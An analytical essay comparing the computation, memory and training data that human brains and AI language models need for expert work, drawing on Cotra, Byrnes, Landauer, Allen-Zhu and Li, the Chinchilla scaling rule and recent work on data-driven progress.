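Cotra's evolution anchor treats the newborn brain as the result of a long search. She estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals alive at a typical moment perform about 1e25 FLOP/s, and multiplied this by roughly a billion years. The result is about 1e41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than her lifetime anchor. She gave the lifetime anchor 5 percent of her weight and the evolution anchor 10 percent. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, of how much training a neural network would need if it used about as much computation as a brain to run.

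Neither anchor firmly bounds how much computation current methods need. A lifetime's computation is enough only for a learner that starts out as well designed as a baby. Evolution was a blind and wasteful search, so a deliberate one might need far less computation. But the 1e41 estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

The two anchors are so far apart because it is unclear how much evolution contributed. The human genome holds less than about 1 gigabyte, far too little to specify each of the brain's 1e14 synapses. It must instead encode a design and some instincts, with most of the detail learned. This supports Byrnes's view that a small team could work out the design by trial and error. But even a short design can take a very long time to find, so we can't infer from the genome's size how much computation the search needs.

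Byrnes estimates that raising an engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work, because a brain runs at much the same rate whether it is learning or working. The ratio for AI is much larger, and Byrnes doubts that this is mainly because people die before they can finish learning. He thinks that the brain's memory is too small for that explanation, that the explanation fits poorly with the way people's skills level off, and that scaling rules found for transformers are unlikely to hold for the cortex.

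The ratio also varies a lot between artificial systems. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier, ResNet-152, that took about 1e19 FLOP to train and uses about 1e10 FLOP per picture. At ten pictures a second, it would take a little over three years to use as much compute as its training did. Huge ratios therefore come from very large training runs that produce systems needing little compute per task, and aren't a fixed feature of neural networks.

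If Byrnes is right about both the ratio and the speed of the brain, one RTX 4090 could supply the computation of an entire upbringing in about 24 years, and 100 cards could do it in three months. The second figure assumes that the learning can be split among machines, whereas a child's experiences come one after another. Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much for governance. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train such a system, he expects copies would eventually leak, and people could then retrain them for their own purposes at a small fraction of the original cost.

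### Training runs that exceed a lifetime

Training runs passed these lifetime figures some time ago. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP in 2020, five times the figure based on Byrnes's numbers. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2e25, or 20 times Cotra's lifetime anchor. It estimates that the largest runs since then have exceeded 1e26, which is the lifetime figure at the high end of Carlsmith's range. Even the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example, which is small enough to run at home, takes more computation to train than Cotra's lifetime anchor.

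Byrnes argues that if a brain gets from birth to original science on 1e23 or 1e24 FLOP, and a language model given a hundred times as much still doesn't learn new fields the way a person does, then the brain must have a better algorithm. His argument depends on this demanding standard. Models trained beyond the lifetime figure do match professionals on many specified tasks, and a prediction in 2020 that expert-level results would begin to appear at around this amount of training would have been reasonably accurate.

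People who trust in scale can reply that a lifetime was never the right target for a network that starts from random numbers. They think training has to supply some of what evolution gave the baby, so the requirement is somewhere above 1e24, and they would expect models to improve steadily as training grew, as they have. This reply is hard to test because the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and almost any future result would fit between them.

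Drexler's position implies the milder conclusion that nothing special should happen when a training run first matches the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. He argued that machines probably already had the raw capacity, and that AI would develop one service at a time. Those who see software and compute as complements would add that the methods and the large runs arrived together, so the compute totals can't show what either would have achieved without the other.

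The comparison rules out the simple forecast that a lifetime's worth of computation will produce a general human-level mind with whatever method is available. We can't use it to determine how much of the remaining difference comes from the algorithm, because a model and a child also differ greatly in the amount and kind of data they receive and in how much of it they can hold in memory.

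## How much memory expert knowledge takes

A machine that does expert work needs memory as well as speed. How much memory it needs depends on whether we count stored information, capacity or bandwidth. Stored information is what the expert knows, measured in bits with all repetition removed. Capacity is how much the system could hold, and a system may need far more of it while it is still learning. Bandwidth limits how quickly the machine can use that information. These quantities can differ greatly. In Byrnes's example, a language model with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single token has enormous capacity but stores almost no information.

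### What people remember

Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research (not the physicist of Landauer's principle) estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that a normal adult holds about 1e9 bits (125 megabytes) of learned information. He inferred this from memory tests, without counting anything in the brain. According to Merkle (1988), *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer reanalysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would help. In many of the experiments, people who had never seen the material took the same test, and the difference between the two groups' scores showed how much was memory rather than guessing. Landauer converted the result into bits and divided by the time people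 had spent memorising to get a rate of learning.

People remembered close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would collect about 3 billion bits, or 370 megabytes, over 70 years if they forgot nothing.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) summarises Landauer's other methods. In one, he assumed that people store each picture as a random code, and calculated how long the codes must be to explain how well people recognise pictures they have seen. In another, he estimated how many dictionary words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each. All his methods gave the same order of magnitude. Mollica and Piantadosi note that another researcher published a detailed critique and that Landauer replied.

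Merkle thinks the figure is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and points out that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. This omission matters because expert work also depends on skills. A radiologist reading a chest scan uses trained visual skill as well as facts, and nobody knows how many bits that skill takes.

A more recent estimate is also small. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in at least a billion. According to Scientific American, they calculated that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive. At 10 bits per second, the waking hours of 70 years come to about 2 GB.

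Byrnes gets a higher figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He guesses that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could be compressed to 100 GB with little loss, and that the result would still hold 100 times as much as any person knows about vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and the like. A person's knowledge of such things would then take about 1 GB. He thinks that knowledge takes up at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold at most about 10 GB, or 1e11 bits. As a check, he calculates that reaching 10 GB would mean permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems to him, if anything, too high.

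The factor of 100 is a guess, and the result depends directly on it. One commenter objected that Byrnes assumed his conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already contained all the information human-level language requires.

Byrnes withdrew the figure in 2024 after another reader reminded him of memory savants. Kim Peek had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the books would take about 3 GB with sensible compression, but Peek may have needed much more, since he could also memorise phone books, which compress badly. Byrnes now feels comfortable only with a limit of 100 GB, or about 1e12 bits. He says the change has little effect on his other conclusions because he had left himself room for error. But 100 GB, unlike 10 GB, is too much to fit on a gaming card. The best defence of his position is that Peek shows how much a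 brain can hold, while most experts do excellent work without memorising nearly that much.

### Why the brain has so many more synapses

The brain has about 1e14 synapses. If each stored one bit, they would hold 12.5 terabytes (TB) in total, which is 100 times Byrnes's revised limit and 100,000 times Landauer's estimate.

Part of the gap may come from estimating memory by counting the different strengths a synapse could have and converting that number into bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer who could inspect each synapse directly would recover all those bits. A brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons.

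Byrnes's main explanation is that synapses also do calculations. If the brain needs one piece of information in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to hold it. The clearest case is the visual cortex, where each small patch deals with a small part of the visual field and probably has to learn for itself how to detect an edge. An artificial network can learn this once and apply the same numbers everywhere. Byrnes admits that the visual cortex is only 18 percent of the neocortex and that he has no equally tidy explanation for the rest. He also mentions a model in which about ten neighbouring synapses act as one connection, and a suggestion that the brain needs spare synapses because neurons are noisy and sometimes die. Landauer speculated that the surplus lets people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively.

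A chip would avoid some of these problems, since it can read a number once and use it many times, and its memory cells rarely fail. But the commenter who raised the problem of sparse circuits argues that storing knowledge compactly means more computation to use it. For example, a small neural network can encode a 3D scene, but it has to use all its parameters to work out any single point, while a much larger table or tree finds the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain uses the larger, faster kind of storage, and a program that stored the same knowledge in 10 GB would have to compute more. Byrnes doubts this because, by his rough comparison, GPT-3 is compact and still does as much thinking per FLOP as the brain.

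Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, assumes that the machine must store every synapse, using one byte for each. He estimates that this would take 68 TB, which he thinks would require 960 data-centre GPUs and cost perhaps 50 million dollars.

### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure storage much more directly in language models, because they can decide exactly what a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work. They chose nearly all of these details at random, so that a model could not work out one from another. If there are 200 possible birth cities, naming the right one takes log2(200) ≈ 7.6 bits. One person's details total about 47.6 bits, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*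 (2025), which uses the same test on a different type of model.

Allen-Zhu and Li turned the details into short biographies with varied wording and trained models on them from scratch. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes all reached about 2 bits per parameter, so a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly four million people. After some further training, the models could answer questions such as when a given person was born, which showed that they had done more than memorise sentences.

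At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Their experiment supports the storage estimate much better than the comparison. They are guessing that the 20.5 billion words in those sources hold less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word.

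Storing 2 bits per parameter also requires training the model on each fact about 1,000 times, in any wording. A model trained on each fact 100 times stores about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher limit with a different test. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which can't be predicted from one another, so a model can improve only by memorising. As they added more strings, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The capacities they list come from models with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model thousands of times larger is an extrapolation. Memorising a string is easier than storing a fact in a form the model can use to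 answer questions, so the two results are compatible, and 2 bits per parameter seems the better guide for expert knowledge.

It lets us convert the estimates for people into model sizes. The last column allows one byte of memory per parameter.

| Estimate | Bits | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi, knowledge of one's native language | 1.25e7 | 6 million | 6 MB |
| Landauer, everything an adult remembers | 1e9 | 500 million | 0.5 GB |
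| Byrnes, first limit | 1e11 | 50 billion | 50 GB |
| Byrnes, revised limit | 1e12 | 500 billion | 500 GB |
| One bit per synapse | 1e14 | 50 trillion | 50 TB |

The table lists Byrnes's 10 GB as 50 GB because he assumed knowledge could be stored with no wasted space, while a language model takes about four bytes of memory to store one byte of knowledge. The first row shows the risk of relying on stored information alone, since nobody has built a model with 6 million parameters that understands English as well as an adult does. Mollica and Piantadosi get most of their total by allowing 300 bits for the meaning of each of 40,000 words and idioms.

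### Rare facts, and looking them up

A model with 30 billion parameters could hold at most 6e10 bits, 60 times Landauer's estimate of an adult's memory. That seems like enough space for any one expert's knowledge, though the model may store other information instead.

Compression can reduce how much knowledge a model holds. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss when they stored each parameter in 8 bits, but at 4 bits the capacity fell to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the 30-billion-parameter model, which needs 4-bit storage to fit on a gaming card, would hold 2.1e10 bits. A 15-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits would take up the same 15 GB and hold 3e10 bits, so it might be better for factual knowledge. However, they tried only one compression method, and a model that stores less than its capacity may lose less.

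The training text matters more. Specialist facts are rare on the internet, and a model has to learn them among everything else. When seven-eighths of the training text was worthless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the number of useful facts a model could store fell by a factor of 20. At 1,000 appearances, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold without extra hardware.

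Larger models still answer more questions about obscure facts correctly. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 published models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as when a minor institution was founded or what field a little-known computer scientist works in. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. On the fitted line, a 30-billion-parameter model answers about 48 percent of the questions and a one-trillion-parameter model about 72 percent. Even the largest model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could not reliably identify researchers with only 10 to 50 citations.

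Newer models were not measurably better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. Li cites a finding that capability per parameter on standard tests doubles about every 3.5 months. If factual recall followed this trend, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 15 points a year. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by less than 2 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Letting a model reason before answering added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions. Li concludes that better software can compress skills but not arbitrary facts.

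His method exaggerates the effect of size somewhat. He used six reference models to sort the questions by the size of model that could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But most of the 93 models weren't among the six, and this selection of questions explains the flat trend over time less easily. Models of equal size also score differently, so a model with a given score could be about three times larger or smaller than the fitted line suggests.

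A small model could learn rare facts if they were repeated more often in training, but this takes a lot of compute. Suppose a fact takes 20 tokens to state and must appear 1,000 times in training for the model to learn it. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, teaching one fact to the 30-billion-parameter model takes 3.6e15 FLOP, or 43 seconds on an RTX 4090 at full speed. A million facts would take about 16 months on the same card.

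Looking facts up takes far less memory than storing them in the model. The text of the English Wikipedia, about 4.5 billion words or 27 GB, fits easily on an ordinary disk. The disk is slow, but the machine reads only the passages it needs. Li cites 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that the models failed to recall on their own.

Retrieval works best when the question contains the search terms. A pharmacist can look up a maximum dose by the drug's name, but a doctor who has never heard of a rare disease may not realise there is anything to look up. Byrnes makes a related point about human memory, that most of what people know stays inactive until another thought brings it to mind. In an invented conversation, a man sees no resemblance between a painting and a drawing from his schooldays until a friend mentions the drawing. A small expert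 machine could therefore keep the details on disk, but it would need enough knowledge in its parameters to recognise which details matter. Nobody has measured how much knowledge that takes for any profession.

### Reading the memory fast enough

In the worked example at the start, memory bandwidth limited the 30-billion-parameter model to about 67 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, because the chip had to read all 15 GB for each token. At that rate the card performs about 4e12 FLOP/s, or 5 percent of its top speed.

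Reading the model's weights from memory once could serve about 20 conversations at the same time, if there were enough memory to hold them all. A single user can also benefit by having the model try a problem 20 ways in parallel. Speeding up a single chain of reasoning is much harder.

A mixture-of-experts model partly avoids this limit by dividing many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and using only a few groups for each token. If the model still has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, it still needs 15 GB of memory, because the next token may need any of the groups. But the chip reads only 1.5 GB per token, so it could produce 670 tokens a second.

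The model loses little knowledge in exchange. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same total size, although it used 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time. Li's results agree, since total parameters predicted his scores better than active parameters did. Using few parameters at a time also makes slower, cheaper memory more useful. If a PC's main memory delivers 1e11 bytes per second, a tenth of the card's rate, it could still supply the 3 billion active parameters 67 times a second. Parallel conversations gain less, because different conversations use different experts.

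Long documents push the other way. To avoid reprocessing everything at each step, a model stores some intermediate results for every token in its context, which is the text it is currently working with. In a typical design with 48 layers, each layer might store 2,048 numbers per token at 2 bytes each:

48 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.2 MB per token

A context of 40,000 tokens, roughly 30,000 words, would then take up 8 GB, and the chip has to read all of it for each new token. The table gives the upper limits for one conversation.

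| Model and context | Memory needed | Read per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short context | 15 GB | 15 GB | 67 |
| Ordinary, 40,000 tokens | 23 GB | 23 GB | 43 |
| Mixture of experts, short context | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 670 |
| Mixture of experts, 40,000 tokens | 23 GB | 9.5 GB | 105 |

The long context almost fills the card and removes most of the mixture-of-experts model's speed advantage. A million tokens would need about 200 GB. Developers can shrink these stored results, for example by using fewer bits or by limiting some layers to recent text. But text that the model looks up also fills the context, so looking things up saves memory only if the machine can pick out short passages.

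Byrnes expected working memory to add little to his 10 GB, because a brain could keep a small record for each of its roughly 20 billion cortical neurons. He also thinks the card's bandwidth is very likely enough for thinking at human speed, since it can read all 10 GB 100 times a second. If the card could hold 100 GB, it could read all of it only 10 times a second, though fewer reads might be enough if most knowledge is dormant at any moment.

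### Room to learn

In his second correction in 2024, Byrnes said he had confused useful information with memory capacity. He now suggests that a learner keeps track of a vast number of small hypotheses about the world, almost all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. Only a small part of its memory holds the beliefs it acts on, and it can discard the rest when learning is over. This would explain some of the brain's surplus synapses. It would also explain why machine-learning practitioners commonly find that training a large model and then compressing it gives better results than training a small one from the start.

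If he is right, a machine that can hold an expert's knowledge may be much too small to acquire it. Standard training already takes more memory than running the model. Besides the parameters, it stores the latest correction to each one, a more precise copy and two running averages, about 16 bytes per parameter in all. A 30-billion-parameter model needs 480 GB for this, or 20 gaming cards. One card has room to train about 1.5 billion parameters. At 2 bits each, these could store 3 billion bits, three times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. If stored information were all that mattered, one card would be large enough to train an expert, so the argument that it is too small depends on how much spare capacity learning requires.

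The easiest way to avoid the problem is to start from a model that someone else has trained. The owner of a gaming card can adapt the 15 GB model to a new task by freezing it and training a small set of added parameters, but most of the learning has already happened on the big machine.

Byrnes can't avoid this problem as easily, because he believes a real AGI must keep learning while it works. He answers that updating the many minor hypotheses probably accounts for less than 1 percent of the brain's activity, and that the machine could do the rest of its thinking from a much smaller, compressed store. He concedes that memory bandwidth might still be a huge constraint.

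Evidence also suggests that a learner can manage with little spare capacity if it has plenty of data. Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text as well as random strings. On the text, the models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they began to learn general patterns. Commercial models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 TB of text, though at 3.6 bits per parameter it could memorise less than 4 GB. The commenter who defended large, sparse circuits thinks the brain does the opposite, using many synapses to learn from little data, because synapses take it few resources and experience is slow to collect. By his estimate, the brain's language areas learn from at least 100 times less text than GPT-3 did. A small machine might therefore make up for missing capacity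 with extra data, if enough expert material exists.

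## How much data it takes to become expert

People need surprisingly little language data to become experts. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to the estimate behind the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest in training language models on small amounts of text. At the higher rate, a person hears 140 million words by the age of twenty. Reading for an hour a day from the age of ten adds about 55 million. Ten years of professional study and work, with four hours of reading on 300 days a year, might add 150 million. The expert has then heard or read about 350 million words, or slightly under half a billion tokens. The 30-billion-parameter model in the worked example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 30,000 times as many.

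The gap in practice varies a lot from task to task. A chess player who plays ten games a day for twenty years gets through 73,000 games, while DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from more than 40 million games against itself, about 600 times as many. In 2017 a Stanford group trained CheXNet, a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, on about 110,000 images and reported that it beat the average of four radiologists. A radiologist who reads 50 scans each working day sees about 60,000 in five years, a little over half as many. These counts leave out earlier visual experience. CheXNet had already learned from more than a million ordinary photographs, and the radiologist had spent decades looking at things. The group also tested CheXNet on only one narrow task.

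### Sights, instincts and breadth

Words are only a small part of what people take in. The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* estimates that the senses together take in about 5 petabytes a year, or roughly 1,000 trillion tokens. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) questions whether a three-year-old has had less training data than Llama 65B, a language model Meta trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At the forum post's rate, a child would take in that many tokens within a day of birth.

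Most of this data is redundant, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next. People blind from birth become lawyers and mathematicians, even though they miss most of the 5 petabytes. A child may well learn about objects, causes and other people through the senses, while a language model has to work these out from text. But a lawyer learns contract law almost entirely through language.

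Another way to narrow the gap is to count the memories people replay in their heads. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that language models also learn more from a fixed amount of text if they read it about four times. A critic replied that people mostly don't pay attention to anything else while replaying a memory, so the replay replaces new data instead of adding to it.

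Evolution might have done much of the learning in advance. In *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, an online discussion, one participant quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's counterargument, given earlier, that the genome is large enough to hold a design but not a trained model. But a short design can still save a lot of data. Another participant suspects that evolution found compact biases that give the brain roughly the right structure from the start, while a language model has to discover that structure from its training text.

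The comparison also understates how efficiently models learn, because they learn much more than any one person. If a model learned 1,000 professions with no overlap, at half a billion tokens each, it would need 500 billion tokens. The 15-trillion-token model was trained on 30 times that. Professions actually overlap a lot, because they all share a language, so breadth probably explains less of the gap than this calculation suggests.

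Patel has a better argument that the gap is real. Once people have an education, they don't need 100 professors to teach them a new programming language, while an AI model seems to need something like that even after pre-training. If pre-training merely made up for evolution and childhood, later skills should take little data to learn. Some do, since a trained model can often learn a simple task from a few examples in its context. But it loses what it learned when the context ends, and developers still collect thousands of examples of a skill they want it to keep.

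### The Chinchilla rule and a brain-sized model

With a fixed budget of compute, developers can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best division, and people call their result the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built with it. They fitted the loss to a formula in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

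loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The first term is an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model. The second is the penalty for having too few parameters (N), and the third is the penalty for having too little data (D). Training compute is proportional to N × D, so for a fixed amount of compute, reducing one penalty increases the other. The best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. With a hundred times more compute, the model should therefore be ten times larger and train on ten times more text.

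Developers often depart from the rule on purpose. The 30-billion-parameter model was trained on 500 tokens per parameter. Under the rule, the best use of the same compute would have been a 150-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, but that model would not fit on a gaming card and would need five times as much computation for every answer.

If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses counts as a parameter, the rule calls for 2e15 tokens, or two to three times as many with the synapse counts in AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*. How far a lifetime falls short depends on what counts as a token. If only words count, the expert has had about one four-millionth of the data required. The shortfall of about 10,000 times that appears in this debate assumes nearly 500 pieces of data in every waking second of the first twenty years. At ten pieces a second, the brain would need about 10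 million years to take in 2e15 tokens. Byrnes credits Carl Shulman with the suggestion, mentioned earlier, that people die before a brain of this size can finish learning.

Byrnes doubts this suggestion for three reasons. First, his revised limit on the brain's memory corresponds to 500 billion parameters. The rule calls for 1e13 tokens for that many parameters, 200 times fewer than the synapse count implies. Second, skills level off, which is evidence against a severe shortage of data, though he admits in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that ageing makes this hard to judge. Third, he thinks the cortex probably learns too differently from a transformer for the rule to apply.

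The last reason is the strongest. Hoffmann and colleagues measured one kind of network on one kind of text, and a commenter in *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* found it bizarre to apply their formula to people at all. The argument from memory is weaker than it was, because Byrnes has since decided that a learner benefits from far more capacity (the N in the formula) than it ends up using. If he is right, the brain may really be very large for the amount of data it receives, and its size may partly explain why it learns so quickly.

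Patel uses the same formula to argue that size can't fully explain the human advantage. At the best balance of size and data, the penalty for size is about 0.82 times the penalty for data. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty could grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss was as bad as before. Because that penalty changes slowly with D, the model could use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, but puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times. The essayist Gwern answers that the formula describes old transformers in runs designed to save compute, not data, so it can't show how much data they could have saved.

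### Buying data efficiency with compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) expect data to become scarcer than compute, because the compute developers use for pre-training grows about fourfold a year and the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. So in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text, about as many words as a person hears by the age of twenty, but as much compute as they could use.

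The usual approach soon failed because of overfitting, in which a model trained too many times on the same text begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Larger models also overfit, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues' best loss with this approach was 3.75.

Their first improvement was stronger regularisation, which means doing more to discourage overfitting. They used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that only patterns that keep recurring in the text have a lasting effect. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, even at 140 times the size given by the Chinchilla rule for that amount of text. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 as model size approaches infinity.

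They then trained several models on the same text, starting each from different random numbers, and averaged their predictions. Together, three models of 300 million parameters reached a lower loss than the 3.43 they had predicted for a single infinitely large model. This is probably because each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the text, and separately trained models learn different ones. They estimated that an infinite number of infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match that.

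The 5.17 figure comes from fitting curves to the limits of other fitted curves, and nobody can train the models it describes. The best group the researchers trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard approach would with 3.75 times as much data. They found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to continue at larger scales. The standard approach already included some repetition and extra parameters, so 5.17 isn't directly comparable with Patel's limit of ten.

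In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. Eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens and then combined, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. One model trained on all 73 billion tokens in the collection scored 39.2 percent. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but some of the gain came from carefully tuning their own training settings, while they took the settings for the large run from earlier work. Using smaller batches and repeating the data raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

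They distilled eight models with 300 million parameters each into one new model of the same size, by training it on a mixture of the original text and text the eight had generated. The new model kept 83 percent of the improvement and takes an eighth as much computation to run. When they used a single model to train a fresh copy of itself, the copy did better than the original and matched the loss of 3.43 predicted for an infinitely large model.

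Training the group of five takes about 1.3e20 FLOP if each model reads the text 16 times. That is some 11,000 times the 1.2e16 FLOP needed to train a model with 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens, the amount given by the Chinchilla rule. An RTX 4090 could still do this in 19 days at full speed, so an individual can get enough hardware to train on a person's lifetime supply of words. But the resulting models are far less capable than a person, and Kim and colleagues had to test theirs on easy questions about school science and everyday physics. The best group beat the best ordinary model by 9 percent.

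The BabyLM results also show how much the data requirement depends on the test. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than 30 entries trained on at most 100 million words. The winner outperformed models trained on trillions of words, on tests mostly of grammar and basic language understanding. Attempts to improve results by ordering the text from simple to difficult, as in childhood, mostly failed. In the following year's contest, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found that entries using more training compute tended to do better, though all had the same limit on data. So a lifetime's words may be enough to learn grammar with today's methods, but the contest has little bearing on expertise in medicine or engineering.

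In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay he labels speculative, Gwern proposes going much further. He suspects that brains generalise well because they are enormous for the amount of data they get, and suggests training enormous networks with strong regularisation and much larger learning steps than usual. A commenter says nobody has come close to a run with, for example, 10 trillion parameters and 100 million tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, training such a model would take 160 terabytes of memory, as much as 6,700 gaming cards have. If Gwern is right, learning from little data takes big machines, at least until someone distils the result into a smaller model. Another commenter thinks careful regularisation would produce the same generalisation without the extreme size.

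### How developers train expert skills now

AI companies have mostly dealt with the shortage of expert data by paying doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that organise this work, at around $1 billion each. If all of that revenue went to specialists at $100 an hour, it would pay for 20 million hours of work. At 500 words an hour, they would write 10 billion words, less than a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training set. Companies still pay for this material, so it must be worth far more per word than web text.

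Synthetic data, which models write, costs much less. A large model can turn one textbook chapter into hundreds of exercises with worked answers. The model's knowledge limits what it can add, and its errors end up in the data unless someone filters them out. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes describes a variant in which developers have a model think about a problem for a long time, then train it or a smaller model to reach the same answer with less thinking.

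Developers don't need example answers when a program can check the result. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model tries each problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model has to succeed occasionally at the start, or there is nothing to reinforce. Millidge thinks the method began to work partly because better training data had made models good enough to get some answers right. Companies now build working copies of websites, file systems and other software for the models to practise in.

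This is another way of turning compute into data. If the 30-billion-parameter model makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time, it uses 6e16 FLOP, or 12 minutes on an RTX 4090 at full speed. A million problems would take 23 years, not counting the computation for adjusting the parameters. The owner of a single card could use the method to teach a model a narrow skill but not a whole profession.

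### How much of the progress comes from data

Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the "algorithmic progress" since about 2022, a term people often use for any improvement that more compute doesn't explain. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was aimed at the kinds of tasks it is tested on. Llama 2 was trained mostly on whatever was on the web, and probably retains more obscure material such as old forum posts. Millidge also cites the amount companies spend on data and Microsoft's Phi models, which did well for their size after training on carefully chosen and synthetic text.

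Millidge calls his evidence "vibes", and the comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 does not hold compute fixed. Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so Qwen3 also used far more compute for a given number of parameters. Millidge names reinforcement learning on checkable problems as the main exception to his claim, and thinks new designs had begun to matter more by 2025. He suggested settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

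*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on Patel's website, pairs seven published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years. At 1e19 FLOP, which takes a day and a half on a gaming graphics card, replacing the oldest text with the newest had a compute-equivalent gain of 12. Replacing the oldest recipe with the newest had a gain of 3.7. Replacing both had a gain of about 15, much less than 44, the product of the separate gains.

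This supports Millidge's claim for small models. But the scores come from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and the data that helps most depends on the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than the older collection of pages linked from Reddit, perhaps because the tests contain little law or science. A large model also has the capacity to learn from mediocre text, so careful selection may help it less. Many changes to the recipes are meant to keep very large runs stable, which doesn't help in a run this small. The study also leaves out expert-written and synthetic data, so it tests only part of Millidge's claim.

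Byrnes's rougher estimate is similar. He guesses that better data cut the cost of matching GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 8 when using nanochat, a small modern program. He got this number mostly by estimating the other savings and attributing the rest to better data.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, agrees with Millidge in part. He thinks most of the software progress may have come from better data, and finds the argument about synthetic data and distillation the most convincing. In one early case, a distilled model kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Ho also thinks data best explains why models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that data accounts for that much of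 it. He thinks improvements whose gains grow with scale were also important.

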